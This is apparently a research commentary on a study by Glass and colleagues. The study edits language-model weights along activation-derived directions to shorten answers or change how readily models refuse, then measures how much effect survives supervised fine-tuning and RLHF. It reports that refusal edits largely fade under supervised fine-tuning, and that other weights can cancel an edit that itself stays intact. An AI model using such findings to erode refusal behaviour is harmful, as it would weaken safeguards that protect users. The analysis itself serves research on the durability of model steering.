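They tested two edits, one to the length of the models' answers and the other to how readily the models refuse requests. For the first, they compared activations with and without an instruction to answer briefly, which gave a direction $d$ of length one, and then strengthened that direction in the matrices that write to the residual stream:

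$$W' = W + a\,d d^\top W$$

The edit scales up whatever the matrix already writes along $d$, much as Steer2Edit does, with a separate strength $a$ for each layer. On 300 questions that asked for a very brief summary, it cut the mean answer length from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned every weight on about 262,000 general question-and-answer examples.

| Model | Unedited: mean tokens | Edited | Edited, then fine-tuned | Share of effect kept |
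|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 118% |
| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 122% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 29% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −3% |
| Average | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 73% |

The models kept 73% of the effect on average, but none was close to that figure. The three Llama models kept all of it or gave even shorter answers, while SOLAR's answers returned to their original length. Qwen's low percentage overstates the loss, because its answers were short to begin with and grew by only about ten tokens.

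The 73% figure may also overstate how well the edit's effect lasts. In two of the Llama models, fine-tuning made the answers even shorter than the edit had, so the training data may encourage brevity by itself. Glass and colleagues don't report how long unedited models' answers are after the same fine-tuning, which would test this. They do report that comparison for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that score well with a model of human preferences. After RLHF, edited models' answers averaged 59.4 tokens and unedited models' averaged 95.9, so the edit's effect clearly lasted through that training.

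The refusal edit lost most of its effect in supervised fine-tuning but almost none in RLHF. Glass and colleagues conclude that an effect fades more when the training data reward the opposite behaviour. That is plausible, but they used one dataset for each kind of training and didn't vary the amount of opposing data.

### An intact edit doesn't mean intact behaviour

The old behaviour can return even when training leaves the edit almost entirely in place. Glass and colleagues measured how far each edited matrix had returned to its original strength along $d$, where 0% means that the edit is fully in place and 100% means that the original strength is back. The average over all twenty runs was 0.4%, and no run reached 2%. In the brevity runs with supervised fine-tuning, the highest value was 0.1%, even though SOLAR's answers had returned to their full length.

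A model with only two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the output is $w_2 w_1 x$, with both weights equal to 1, and the edit raises $w_1$ to 2. If fine-tuning then lowers $w_2$ to 0.5, the output is the same as before the edit, even though $w_1$ is still 2. A real model has billions of other weights that could compensate, and Glass and colleagues didn't trace which ones did.

The percentages are low partly because fine-tuning changed the matrices along $d$ by only about 1.2% of their original strength in that direction. A change that small could have reversed only a little of a large edit, even if it had directly opposed the edit. Fine-tuning mostly moved the weights in other directions. In the six runs that allowed an exact comparison, the average cosine between its change and the pattern that would restore the original was 0.071. The figures therefore don't show that the edits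 are especially durable, but they do show that a small amount of training elsewhere can be enough to cancel a much larger edit.

Comparing a model's weights with a known direction works well for finding a deliberate edit, but it could show that a brevity edit was still in place in SOLAR after its effect on answer length had gone, so developers need to test the behaviour again after each round of training. Adding more of the same direction may not help if the model now produces the behaviour in another way, though Glass and colleagues only suggest this and didn't try it.

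They prefer steering at run time where the software allows it, because the developer can compute a new vector after fine-tuning. That is good advice for a company that serves its own model, but less useful to a developer who publishes the weights, since anyone who downloads them can leave the vector out.

All of these edits started as directions in the activations, whereas contrastive weight steering gets its direction from two fine-tunes and usually spreads the change over many more directions in each matrix. That might make the change harder for later training to work around, but Glass and colleagues didn't test this. They also didn't include a model trained to be brief in the ordinary way, which would have shown whether built-in steering fades faster than other training. They leave open what happens when the later fine-tuning uses LoRA, or when somebody compresses the model by storing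 its weights with fewer bits.
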